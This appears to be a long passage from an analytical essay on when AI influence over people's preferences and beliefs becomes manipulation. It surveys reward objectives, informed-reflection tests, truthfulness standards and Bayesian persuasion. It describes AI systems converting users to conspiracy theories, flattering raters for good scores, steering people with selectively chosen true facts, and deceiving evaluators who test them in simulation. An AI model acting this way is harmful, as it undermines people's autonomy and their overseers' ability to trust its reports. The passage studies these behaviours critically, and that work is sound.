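| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | AI converts him, given three steps or more | AI leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, about the next step only | AI leaves him alone | AI pushes him into poetry |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | AI leaves him alone | AI pushes him into poetry |
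| Final reward | The person at the end | AI converts him | AI pushes him into poetry, then lets him stop |
| Natural shifts reward | The person they would have been without the AI | AI leaves him alone | AI pushes him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the AI doesn't change who that is | AI leaves him alone | AI leaves him alone |
| Privileged reward | One version, chosen as the correct one | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
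| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | AI leaves him alone | AI leaves him alone |

An AI that maximizes real-time reward can act against a person's preferences at every moment, even though the person judges each moment as they live it. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in the first state of mind, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 in the second. The person prefers inaction in both states. But inaction returns them to the first state, where it scores only 5 a step, so the AI keeps influencing them to collect 20 a step.

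This happens because the objective adds up scores from different selves as though they used a common scale. The original Bob could try to protect himself by scoring exposure at −10,000, but the converted Bob could raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop. Averaging the two Bobs' scores equally doesn't protect the original Bob either. Over three steps, exposure averages 0 and inaction averages −135, so the AI would convert him, partly because the converted Bob, who doesn't exist yet, would give inaction a low score. Pettigrew, a philosopher who works on decisions by people whose values change, proposes a weighted average of past, present and future selves. Giving the original Bob about two thirds of the weight would be enough to prevent the conversion, but it is hard to justify that weight without first deciding that conversion is bad.

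Under myopic reward, a person's current self judges only the next step, so the AI gains nothing from changing people gradually. But Derek likes the idea of a day as a poet, so the AI still encourages him every day. Similarly, readers enjoy clickbait now and become disillusioned later, and a system rewarded only for the next step doesn't account for that.

Initial reward treats the person's starting preferences as permanent consent. If Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrived, the AI would keep him one and talk him out of any doubts. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns at the outset what a user called Charlie wants. If Charlie approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought, the chatbot may encourage them even though he would have come to question them. In Derek's case, the AI follows the original Derek's judgement and leaves the later Derek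 with a life he scores at −10 a step.

Updating the AI's picture of the person doesn't fully prevent this. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose assistants learn their values and also pull them towards the values already learned. Let V be a person's position on some value and M the assistant's estimate of it. At each step, leaving other influences aside,

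V moves by α(M − V), and M moves by λ(V − M)

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull and λ is how fast it learns. If a woman's values have just shifted from 0 to 1, and her assistant still has her at 0, then with α = 0.2 and λ = 0.1 the two will meet at one third. She loses two thirds of her change of mind to an assistant that was only trying to match her. In their simulations of whole populations, Tomašev and colleagues found that strong, unchanging alignment of this kind could lock groups into values that no longer suited their circumstances.

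Natural shifts reward avoids freezing people's preferences by using the ones they would have developed without the AI. Derek would have stayed ambitious without it, so the AI still pushes him into poetry. This objective also rules out helping people develop better preferences than they would have reached alone. Constrained real-time reward goes further and forbids any policy that makes a person's states of mind develop differently than they would have without the AI. It protects Bob and Derek, but in most of the examples the only policy it permits is to do nothing.

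The remaining option is to choose one version of the person as the authority. We can't make this choice by formula, because a change that many people would favour can have the same numbers as Bob's. In Carroll and colleagues' example, an AI personal trainer can nudge a woman called Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she is energised she wants them always, even when she is tired. Many people would side with the energised Diana, who has been influenced, and with the original Bob, who has not.

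The numbers don't show how the person changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studies people whose moral judgments are unstable over time and concludes that an AI's designers need to know this before they can decide which judgments to follow. Later answers should count for more if they come from fuller deliberation, but perhaps designers should ignore them if they come from people who have stopped considering everything in front of them. That seems right, but it means deciding which changes are legitimate before deciding whose consent counts, and consent was supposed to settle which changes are legitimate.

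### Thanking the AI afterwards

Final reward relies on retrospective consent. This has some merit, since people often understand what happened to them only afterwards, and many adults are grateful that somebody made them learn to read. But it gives the AI the strongest reason to change people. The converted Bob approves of his conversion, so the AI has an incentive to convert him even if there is only one step.

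In Derek's case, the best policy is for the AI to keep him writing poetry until the last step and then let him stop. His old admiration for poets returns, and he looks back with approval on a period he hated at the time.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that ordinary chatbot training resembles this objective, because people rate answers after reading them. A model can earn a good rating by helping the reader, or by using flattery, a confident tone or omissions to make the reader think it helped.

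Philosophers had the same dispute about nudges. As Carroll and colleagues summarise it, Paul and Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it left them better off. Pettigrew replies that this test is misleading when the nudge itself produced the judgement. He suggests requiring the person to agree, both before and after, that the nudge is good for them. This would protect Bob, who objects beforehand, and Derek the poet, who objects afterwards. It would also stop the trainer from nudging Diana while she is tired.

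People's gratitude for having been taught to read is good evidence that they were treated well, because they could easily have felt otherwise. Plenty of adults resent the piano lessons their parents forced on them. If an AI can foresee who will be grateful, and can also make people grateful, their gratitude is very weak evidence that it treated them well.

Regret is also an unreliable test of manipulation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbots may disempower their users, sets out rules for recognising conversations in which an AI has distorted someone's values. The rules distinguish regretting an action because it turned out badly from regretting values taken over from the AI. They also exclude cases where the AI helped users articulate values they already had, or corrected a factual mistake on which a moral view depended. These distinctions are useful for people who have begun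 to regret what happened, but they don't help with Bob, who has no regrets once he has been converted.

### A veto for every possible self

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal extends Pettigrew's condition to every state of mind the person could come to have. A policy is unambiguously desirable if each of these selves would score it at least as high as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀), for every θ in Θ

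EU_θ(π) is the total score that self θ would expect under policy π. This condition amounts to unanimous consent, since every possible self has a veto. It has the same form as Turner's non-obstruction, but with possible selves in place of possible goals. ParetoUD, the last objective in the table, adds that the AI shouldn't choose a policy if another permitted policy would be better for some self and worse for none.

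The rule allows some influence. Suppose Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI could convince Taylor to do either. Taylor would later prefer whichever career the AI had encouraged, but the future cook and the future teacher would both agree with the present Taylor that remaining stuck is the worst outcome. The AI may therefore encourage either career.

Each of Taylor's possible selves consents to being rescued from indecision, but the rule leaves open who picks the career, so the AI may pick it. An AI with its own reasons for wanting more cooks could make Taylor a cook and still satisfy every possible Taylor. Carroll and colleagues let the tie between careers be broken arbitrarily, and suggest that methods for dividing gains fairly among people might do better.

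The unanimity test also compares the AI's offer only with no help at all. People will accept a bad offer if the alternative is nothing, which is one reason we doubt that consent given in desperation is fully voluntary. If an addict would otherwise die, every version of him might choose being deceived into treatment over being left alone, even if an honest approach would have worked nearly as well.

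More often, one self objects and the AI can't act. The original Bob vetoes the conspiracy theories, the unhappy Derek vetoes the poetry, and the tired Diana vetoes the nudge. Inaction always passes, because no self can score inaction lower than inaction. The problem gets worse as the AI becomes more persuasive, because every self that some policy could produce has a veto. A weak AI might be able to turn Taylor into a cook or a teacher, while a superintelligence might also be able to turn Taylor into someone who treasures indecision and would veto any help in choosing a career. If it could turn people into almost anyone, at least one of their possible selves would probably object to whatever it proposed. The rule would then forbid even honest help because of objections from selves that only manipulation could create.

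Ignoring selves that only manipulation could produce would solve this, but that needs a definition of manipulation.

### Limiting the change instead

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on the model but reject its caution. They think ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice, and that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. They would let an AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within several constraints. The AI shouldn't set the person's short-term wants against their longer-term values, or make their factual beliefs less accurate. The person at the end of the period should broadly endorse what happened. Their preferences may move only so far and so fast from a baseline. When the AI is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

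The rule about beliefs improves on the original model because it distinguishes Bob from Diana. If the conspiracy theories are false, converting Bob to them makes his beliefs less accurate, while nudging Diana to exercise doesn't make hers less accurate. The rule doesn't help Derek, who could want the wrong life without being wrong about any fact. It also doesn't apply to moral disagreement, which Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave out.

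The test of endorsement relies on the judgment of the person's final self, as final reward does. The other limits make the test more trustworthy because they restrict how far the AI can change the person to get approval. Within those limits, the AI could still choose the version of the person who would approve most.

The limit on distance has a gap of its own. At each step t, it restricts

d(E[θ_t | π], E[θ_t | π₀])

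which is the distance between the person's average preferences under the AI's policy and under the baseline. An AI that tossed a coin, and made someone a fanatic for one of two opposite causes depending on how it landed, could leave the average exactly where it was. Comparing the full range of possible preferences, as Harms does, would catch this. Kanwal and Tran describe their proposal as a sketch and leave the sizes of the limits, the baseline and the measure of distance for others to settle. They note that the right baseline for an educational AI might be a human tutor.

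### Helping people without a theory

Carroll and colleagues find fault with every objective but remain cautiously optimistic. They point out that people change one another all the time and generally manage to help in ways that others find acceptable, without any theory of which version of a person to serve. They compare this with voting, which countries still use even though mathematicians have proved that no method of combining people's preferences can satisfy every reasonable requirement.

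This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an AI must have a perfect objective to help anybody. A friend who drags Diana out for a run makes a guess based on knowing her, without calculating the wishes of all her possible selves, and apologises if the guess was wrong. An AI might learn to make similar guesses, and the eight objectives could then serve as warnings about particular mistakes.

The example of Diana and her friend is less reassuring about a superintelligence. Human help is acceptable partly for reasons that have little to do with the helper's good judgement. Diana's friend can't predict her very well, and her other friends would notice if she began to change for the worse. She also has some influence over the friend. We learned what counts as acceptable help among people with roughly equal powers, and those standards may not work without that equality.

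The standards can also change. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes considers an AI that learns from people which interactions they regard as good or bad, and sticks to the good ones. He doubts that this would restrain an AI with strong aims of its own, because human judgement and culture can shift gradually. Each step might be acceptable to the people living at the time, even when those people would have horrified their grandparents. Much moral progress has also happened this way, so the grandparents' horror doesn't settle whether a change is good or bad.

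## What people would endorse after informed reflection

We could avoid siding with either the grandparents or the grandchildren by asking what each would conclude if they saw all the evidence and had time to think about it. Influence would then be acceptable if it moved people towards those conclusions and manipulative if it moved them away. Under this criterion, premise 5 of the argument from foreseen influence is false, because an AI may pick how people change if they would endorse the change on informed reflection. The criterion is also harder to exploit than a test based on gratitude. The converted Bob approves of his conversion because the AI made him into someone who would, but a Bob who had read the evidence on both sides might not.

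### A test of effects

Tarsney calls a statement manipulative if it tends to move a person's choice further from the one she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions", and deceptive if it does the same to her beliefs about some question. She is in semi-ideal conditions if she has seen all the available relevant information and has had enough time to think the matter through. His definition doesn't require intent or covertness.

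Tarsney's conditions fall short of ideal because he doesn't assume that a person in them understands everything she sees or reasons well about it. He wants conditions that researchers could roughly recreate, so that they could find out what people conclude without arguing about what a perfectly rational person would. The standard is the advice that a person in these conditions would give her actual self. For example, a fully informed patient doesn't need a second opinion, but she might advise her uninformed self to get one.

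Tarsney looks at effects partly because true statements can mislead, as when a news channel reports one crime after another by members of the same group. He also wants a test that doesn't permit paternalism. An AI designed to give people the beliefs the evidence supports might hide a vaccine's side effects from those who would overreact to them, and one designed to do people good might exaggerate the benefits of exercise. In both cases somebody has to decide what is rational or good, so the AI would end up promoting the views of its developers or regulators. Tarsney's test avoids this by measuring an AI's effects on people only against their own considered views.

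Suppose a woman thinks there is a 0.5 probability that a new bus lane will shorten her commute, and would settle on 0.6 under semi-ideal conditions. If an AI's statement moves her to 0.58, the statement passes, because she is now 0.02 from her considered view instead of 0.1. If it moves her to 0.9, it fails, because she is now 0.3 away, even though she moved in the right direction.

By this measure, the AI can leave her anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7. It has much more freedom with people who start out badly mistaken. If she had started at 0.1 and would settle on 0.5, the AI could leave her anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. She could end up 90% confident of something she would consider equally likely to be true or false after looking into it, and the statement would still pass.

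For choices, Tarsney asks whether a statement leads a person to an option she would consider worse than the one she would have chosen without it. Suppose that, left alone, she would choose the worst of five pension plans. An AI talks her into the fourth best because its owner earns a commission on that plan. The fourth best is still better than the worst, so the AI passes this test, even though it could just as easily have led her to the best one.

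The test also ignores how the AI gets people to a choice. The father in Sunstein's example, who uses guilt to get his adult child to visit, would pass if the child would endorse visiting after informed reflection. Tarsney accepts such results. He thinks an AI may rely on people's trust or intuitions if doing so leads them to choices they would endorse on informed reflection. But the child could be glad to have visited and still resent the guilt. If manipulation is a fault in how someone influences another, Tarsney's test leaves part of it out.

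### Measuring it, and defending against it

To apply the test directly, researchers would compare what people believe or choose before and after reading an AI's output with what they endorse once they have seen the evidence and thought about it. They would need to repeat this across many people and topics. Tarsney thinks this is unrealistic on a large scale, because evaluating even one model would take thousands of hours of human work, and companies can cheaply produce new variants of a model.

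Tarsney would therefore rely mainly on "defensive systems", AIs that detect misleading statements and add context to them. Developers could train such a system by rewarding comments that move readers towards the conclusions people reach after long inquiry. Evidence of those conclusions is expensive to collect, but developers would need to do so only about once per generation of AI. He would also have AI-written content carry a record of the model that wrote it, the prompt and the full original output. Pensioners could then find out, for example, if a political campaign had told a model to frighten them.

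Tarsney thinks that even a weaker AI has an advantage when it defends people against a deceptive superintelligence. The defender only has to show people the evidence for claims they would believe once they saw it, whereas the deceiver has to keep its lies consistent and overcome people's tendency to believe what the evidence supports. He points out that most scams fool only a tiny fraction of their targets, and that Plato couldn't persuade the Syracusans to adopt his ideal state.

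Experiments on conspiracy theories by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues only partly support Tarsney. Models that could lie were persuasive both for and against conspiracy theories, but models told to be accurate were much worse at misleading people. A superintelligence might easily mislead people without saying anything false, and Tarsney concedes that a hostile AI might need to deceive people only once or twice.

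He therefore wants defensive systems to examine powerful AIs before the public can use them. A defensive system could put an AI through thousands of conversations with, say, a simulated naive military officer, and erase the AI's memory after each one. The defensive system would have full information about the AI, while the AI would know as little as possible about the defensive system. This could work well on an AI that can't recognise a simulation.

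### Honest mistakes

Thormann (2026) objects in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* that a test based on effects can't distinguish deception from honest error. In one example, Mary thinks Monday is Tuesday because her phone shows the wrong date. John correctly says it is Monday, but she convinces him otherwise by showing him the phone. In another, a chatbot has wrongly learned from internet forums that a seahorse emoji exists, and it persuades a user by linking to one of the forums. Neither Mary nor the chatbot seems to be deceiving anyone, but both have moved someone away from what that person would believe with the relevant information.

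Thormann would require a strategic deceiver to have one internal state that works like a belief that a claim is false and another that works like a desire for the listener to accept it. These states can be very simple. Even a thermostat has something like beliefs and desires in this sense, though only about temperature. Thormann concedes that Tarsney was defining deceptive statements, not deception as such.

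Tarsney's definition is better than Thormann's for deciding whom to protect, though not for deciding whom to blame. Wei Dai's AI, which sincerely argues from a biased moral philosophy, doesn't think it is misleading anyone, so it wouldn't count as a strategic deceiver. It would fail Tarsney's test if users would reject its conclusions after considering the arguments it had undervalued. Thormann answers safety concerns by pointing out that a strategic deceiver can adapt its deception to each listener. Such an AI is probably more dangerous than one that is merely wrong, but a superintelligence with a slight bias and a large audience could also do great damage.

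Another problem is that almost every statement worsens somebody's beliefs about something. A teacher who says that electrons circle the nucleus like planets gives pupils a false picture but also helps them understand chemistry. Tarsney defines deception in relation to a particular question, so the teacher's statement can be deceptive about the paths of electrons without being deceptive about why atoms bond. We would still have to decide which questions matter enough for an AI to avoid misleading people about them.

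### What only the AI knows

Tarsney defines available information as information available to humanity as a whole, such as what is on the public internet. A superintelligence might know much that nobody has published. Suppose it discovers that a common heart drug is dangerous for people with a certain gene, and it warns a man who has the gene. All the published studies favour the drug, so he would endorse taking it under semi-ideal conditions. The warning moves him away from that choice, so it counts as manipulative, while praising the drug would not.

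We could fix this by counting everything the AI knows as available. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* uses a similar standard based on what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew. The warning would then pass, but researchers could no longer recreate the conditions, because nobody could take in everything a superintelligence knows. They would have to trust the AI's account of what it knows and its prediction of what the man would conclude. Requiring the AI to publish its evidence first would help with the gene, which other scientists could check, but it would help less with advice based on millions of small observations that no human could put together.

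The AI could also change the public record. Tarsney expects AI to produce enormous numbers of reviews, news articles and opinion essays. If one AI had written most of the material about the drug, people who read all of it would probably agree with that AI. Its statements would then pass the test because it had already influenced what people would conclude on reflection.

Even if the evidence is fixed, somebody has to decide what order to present it in. Suppose a man thinks there is a 0.5 probability that a local factory is polluting the river. If he reads the chemists' reports and then the residents' testimony, he will settle on 0.7. If he reads them in the opposite order, he will settle on 0.4. An AI's statement that moves him to 0.6 is manipulative if the standard is 0.4, but not if it is 0.7. Tarsney doesn't assume that people reason perfectly, so he can't dismiss either answer as irrational.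 An AI that chose the order could therefore choose which of its own statements counted as manipulative.

Researchers could take this choice away from the AI by showing the material to many similar people in random orders. The average answer might be 0.55, which none of them had given. They couldn't test the man in both orders, because he can't unread the first set of reports. To find out what he in particular would endorse, they would need a prediction from something that knew him very well, quite possibly the AI they were judging.

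### Reflection without a time limit

If the order in which people read things over a few weeks can change their answers, perhaps they need longer to reflect. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes considers using as the standard what a person would eventually work out alone, given infinite time and good circumstances. An AI would be giving counsel if it pushed people towards those conclusions and manipulating them if it pushed them away. Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering but has several doubts. A person with infinite time might go mad, and it is unclear what the standard should be then. Many people might also never arrive at true beliefs, however long they thought.

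The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred has decided on box A, but his "volition" is for box B, because he would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was.

A harder case involves Fred's values. Fred wants to kill a man named Steve and says it's because Steve hurts people. His real reason is that he hates Steve, although he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted to kill Steve. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

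Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should act on the wishes humanity would share if people knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. Where people's future wishes are unpredictable, it should leave their options open. He didn't offer this as a definition of manipulation, but it could still provide a standard for influence. For example, an AI would fail that standard if it encouraged a hatred that the person would reject on informed reflection.

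Yudkowsky is wary of going far beyond what people currently want. He measures the "distance" of a volition partly by how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. Fred would accept box B at once, but he might need years of education to accept some other conclusions, and he couldn't understand the most distant ones. Yudkowsky thinks someone helping a friend should normally go no further than what the friend would readily agree to.

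This looks like a sensible limit for an AI too, but it depends on who is doing the explaining. A superintelligence might need only an afternoon to get a conclusion across to Fred that a human teacher couldn't in ten years. The superintelligence could also make a bad conclusion easy to accept. A rule based on what people would readily agree to therefore restrains an AI less as the AI gets better at persuasion.

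### Many ways to reflect

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Byrnes cites, is drawn to the view that what people should value depends on what idealised versions of them would value. But he doubts that idealisation can give a single authoritative answer. On this view, reflection makes its own result correct, so we can't check the result against a separate fact, as we can with the location of Fred's diamond. Human brains also don't contain a neat list of goals we could hold constant while adding knowledge. We therefore have to decide which ways of changing a person count as reflection and which count as damage.

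In one of Carlsmith's examples, an altruist learns that a certain novel regularly turns readers into egoists and would do the same to her. The novel contains no lies or logical errors. If the idealised version of her has read everything, she has read the novel and become an egoist. The altruist now thinks of the novel as brainwashing, but after reading it she would think it had shown her a better way to live. An AI that recommended the novel would be manipulating her by her current standards but advising her well by those of her idealised self.

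Giving people full information doesn't solve the problem. They might reach different values depending on the order in which they read the same books or had the same experiences. A being with full information would need a mind far larger than any human's, and it might care about things that the original person couldn't understand. Carlsmith imagines such a version of himself insisting that a world of happy puppies would be a terrible mistake compared with some incomprehensible alternative. It is unclear why he should believe this version, even though it started out as him.

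If we let people choose their own method of reflection, they may be torn between methods or choose badly. Somebody might favour a method that protects his current beliefs from any evidence against them. If we reply that he would choose a better method after reflecting properly, we need to know what proper reflection is, which was the original question. It also isn't enough that people would approve of a method after using it, because successful brainwashing would meet that standard.

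Carlsmith considers the reply that most reasonable methods of reflection might lead to similar values, or at least agree on a lot. For example, few people would end up wanting to eat as many bricks as possible, whichever method they used. But he thinks people ultimately have to decide for themselves how much authority to give their hypothetical selves. Yudkowsky also acknowledged that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different stable results.

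These objections are less serious for ordinary deception. If an AI falsely tells Fred that the diamond is in box A, almost any reasonable method of reflection will show that it misled him. The objections matter more when an AI helps people decide what to care about, because then reasonable methods may give different answers.

### The billionaire and his valet

Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* presents increasingly difficult versions of the story of the billionaire and his valet. In the first, the valet only has to choose family photographs to help the billionaire divide his money among his grandnephews, and he can ask what criteria the billionaire wants to use.

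Suppose the billionaire answers that he cares only about whether his grandnephews were kind and considerate. The valet knows that the billionaire also likes flattery and would admit it after gentle coaxing. If the valet selects pictures only for kindness, he ignores something the billionaire really values, but if he coaxes him, he changes what the billionaire says he wants. In a worse version, the valet could get the admission only through conversational tricks that would themselves seem manipulative.

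In the next case, the billionaire is going senile. He partly knows this, and asks the valet to help him decide as he would have decided in his prime. But he underestimates how senile he is, and his picture of himself in his prime is seriously wrong. The valet could serve the billionaire as he is now, as he was in his prime, or as he thinks he was in his prime. Armstrong notes that a similar problem arises if the billionaire's mind is sound but he has large, random mood swings.

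In the last stage, the billionaire wants the valet to teach him what makes a good charity. The valet could appeal to the billionaire's sympathies, or direct his attention to health, animals or economic development, any of which would fit his vague ideas. The valet's teaching will determine where the money goes and what the billionaire cares about from then on.

Armstrong concludes that we have to define non-manipulation by outcomes, since a list of forbidden methods won't restrain a strong enough persuader. We would compare what the billionaire ends up doing, believing or valuing with an idealised version of what he should have done, believed or valued. To make that comparison, the AI must work out what he truly values. But once it knows that, it could pursue those values directly, and a separate rule against manipulation would add little.

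If this argument is right, keeping a strong persuader from manipulating people requires solving nearly the whole problem of learning human values. That would be discouraging, because part of the appeal of a rule against manipulation is that an AI could follow it while people are still working out what they want.

The last step of the argument needs more support, because an AI that thinks it knows the billionaire's values may be wrong. If it acts on its estimate and persuades him to agree, it stops the person most likely to notice the mistake from objecting. A rule against manipulation therefore protects people from an AI's errors about their values, and would be useless only if the AI never made any. Armstrong partly allows for this, since he thinks moderate forms of corrigibility could be useful as training wheels while people build something better.

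### A range of acceptable endpoints

Armstrong also admits that an AI might not need to know exactly what someone should value. It could work out a range of acceptable outcomes and aim for one of them. It could also learn how a person's values depend on evidence it doesn't yet have. For example, it might know that the billionaire should fund mosquito nets if they save many lives and a hospital if they don't, without knowing how well the nets work. But Armstrong thinks the AI would still have to do almost all the work of determining human values.

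That seems too pessimistic, at least about the worst outcomes. The valet doesn't need a theory of the billionaire's true values to know that the billionaire wouldn't endorse leaving him everything. Ruling out what an idealised self would reject requires less certainty than steering people towards something specific that it would want. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, he doesn't think an AI should fill our lives with cheesecake, but he thinks it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

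Knowing the range of outcomes a person could endorse doesn't determine what an AI should do within it. Suppose the billionaire could end up endorsing the nets, the hospital or an animal charity, depending on how he thought about the question. All three are acceptable, so the valet can't choose among them by consulting the billionaire's true values. But helping the billionaire decide is still different from steering him to the charity that employs the valet's brother. A rule against manipulation therefore adds something even for an AI that knows everything about a person's values. We can't derive that rule from the outcomes the billionaire would endorse, because he would endorse any of the three.

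The choice matters more when one AI advises many people. Suppose a million donors have the same vague ideas as the billionaire. If they reflected without the AI, 40 percent would choose the nets, 35 percent the hospital and 25 percent the animal charity. The AI leads all of them to the nets. Every donor supports an acceptable cause, but 600,000 of them give to a different one than they would have chosen on their own, and the hospital and the animal charity get nothing from these donors.

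The AI could try to preserve the original split, which would require predicting how people like these donors tend to decide. That is easier than discovering what each of them truly values. But the original split has no special authority either. In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Christiano suggests that changes such as compulsory schooling, new kinds of work and weaker family ties may have altered people's values over the past few centuries more than AI will, without anyone endorsing the result. An AI that preserved the split would also preserve the effects of those changes, including any that the donors would reject if they understood them.

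## Limits on what the AI may say, know and reach

An AI that advises a million donors could follow the simpler rule of telling them nothing false, which doesn't require knowing what they would endorse on reflection. Designers could also restrict what an AI knows about people or how it can affect them. Such limits are attractive because outsiders can sometimes check them without examining the AI's internal workings or deciding what is good for anybody. They bear on the first two premises of the argument from foreseen influence, because they give the AI fewer ways to change people or make it less able to foresee the changes.

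### Saying only what is true

*Truthful AI* (Evans and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes broad from narrow truthfulness. A broadly truthful AI doesn't lie or mislead people with true statements, and it is clear, informative and open about the limits of its knowledge. A narrowly truthful AI only avoids stating falsehoods. Evans and colleagues would like AI to be broadly truthful, but they propose a standard for the narrow kind because broad truthfulness is too vague to enforce. Under their standard, an AI must avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements it could feasibly have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Whether a statement meets the standard doesn't depend on why the AI made it or how the listener reacted, and the AI may almost always stay silent.

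An AI required to be honest, in the sense of saying only what it believes, could still mislead people. If training rewards it both for being honest and for saying something false, it could satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. Evans and colleagues also describe a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something that her colleagues know is untrue. She has been honest, but the company has still misled the public. A complicated AI system might mislead people in the same way, with no single part saying anything it doesn't believe.

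A truthfulness standard would prevent a lot of deception. Without one, an AI could lie to the people who know least about a subject while telling experts the truth, so that nobody able to spot the lie would hear it. But the standard would still allow the AI to give each listener a different selection of truths.

### The prosecutor's test

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much a person can achieve without lying or hiding anything. A prosecutor wants a judge to convict as often as possible. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but he must by law report the full result.

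If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he runs a perfect test, she convicts the 30 percent who are guilty. He does best with a test that gives a "guilty" result for every guilty defendant and for some innocent ones. Let x be the chance that an innocent defendant gets a guilty result. After seeing that result, the judge should think the probability of guilt is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

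A defendant with a guilty result is at least 50 percent likely to be guilty as long as 0.7x is no more than 0.3, where x is the chance that the test gives a guilty result for an innocent defendant. The prosecutor therefore sets x at 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, the test then gives a guilty result for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge convicts 60 percent of defendants while knowing that only 30 percent are guilty.

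| Investigation | Convictions per 100 | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Correct verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Perfect test | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Prosecutor's test | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

The judge reasons perfectly and knows that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions. She thinks guilt is 50 percent likely in 60 percent of cases and impossible in the rest, so her beliefs average to the correct 30 percent (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a persuader can spread a rational person's beliefs out however he likes, provided that they average to what she believed at the start.

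The prosecutor gains because the judge's verdict changes suddenly at 50 percent. When his test lowers her belief from 30 percent to zero, he loses nothing, since she would have acquitted anyway. If she instead set the sentence in proportion to her belief, no test could change its average length. But many important choices are all or nothing, such as whether to vote for a candidate or have an operation.

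It is debatable whether the prosecutor manipulates the judge. He doesn't lie to her, keep secrets from her or appeal to her weaknesses, and she gets as many verdicts right as she would have without him. But she can complain that he chose the test that served him when another would have told her everything. Either way, the example shows that a rule against falsehood does little to limit steering. An AI could steer people in the same way by choosing which comparison a shopper sees or which scan a patient has first.

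An AI would often have more freedom than the prosecutor, who commits to a test before he knows the result and then has to report it. The AI may already know the facts when it decides which to mention. A perfectly rational listener would allow for this and trust the AI less, but most people can't allow for a selection they don't see.

Language models can already learn this kind of persuasion. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had models try to move a listener towards a claim by choosing what to reveal. Stronger models moved the listener further, and a small model trained by reinforcement learning did about as well as much larger ones. The listener was another language model, so the results show little about how far people would move. As a check, 45 people read 149 of the conversations and generally found the listener's changes of mind reasonable.

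The timing of true information matters too. Cheng and You describe a mathematical model in which circumstances may change at any moment, and the listener will stop doing what the persuader wants once she thinks a change is likely enough. The persuader does best by saying nothing until she is about to stop. From then on, he only sometimes tells her that a change has happened, so that hearing nothing reassures her just enough to continue. A company could keep a subscriber this way without telling her anything false.

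### Representative selection

Designers could also require the AI to select facts fairly. Tarsney gives the example of a carmaker that advertises a safety award without mentioning that a competitor won one from a more credible organisation. People tolerate this from advertisers because they expect it, and because advertisers are not vastly cleverer than their customers. Neither reason would apply to a superintelligence that people trusted.

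Misleading selection is hard to test for. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, reviewed 50 benchmarks for deception in language models. All 50 test whether a model makes things up, but only nine test whether it leaves out something relevant. Three touch on statements that are true but misleading, and none focuses on them. Shi and colleagues explain that researchers have to specify what the model should have said to test for omission, and predict what a listener will infer to test for misleading truths.

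Even a precise rule would leave an AI a lot of choice. Suppose a town is voting on a tram, with 24 relevant facts in favour and 16 against, and a resident has time to hear five of them. A representative selection, which Armstrong wanted for the valet's photo albums, would contain three facts in favour and two against. But there are 2,024 ways to choose the three and 120 ways to choose the two, which makes 242,880 such selections. An AI that knew the resident well could find one that would make her vote for the tram and another that would make her vote against it.

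Drawing the five facts at random would stop the AI from steering her, but it might leave out the most important fact, for example that the tram will double local taxes. If the AI makes important facts more likely to be drawn, it has to decide which are important. It must also decide what counts as one fact. The tram's cost could be one item, or ten if the AI lists the tracks, the depot, the vehicles and other parts separately, which would give cost a larger share of the list.

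A duty to select facts fairly is still worth having. It would rule out the worst cases, such as presenting five facts that all favor one side, and a resident who knew about the duty could object when the AI broke it.

### Asking what a day's research would show

Evans and colleagues suggest that listeners could deal with true but misleading statements by asking more questions. For example, a listener could ask the AI whether a day of independent research would significantly change their mind. If the AI has misled them but can't state falsehoods, it has to either refuse to answer, which is suspicious, or reveal that it left something out. Evans and colleagues call this truthfulness amplification, because it uses an AI's reliability on simple questions to check what it has said about harder ones.

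This would help the judge. After a guilty result, she could ask how likely a perfect test would be to change her verdict. The truthful answer is 50 percent, which might persuade her to insist on a perfect test. It would also help the resident, since an AI that had picked five facts to win her vote would have to admit that the other 35 would change her vote.

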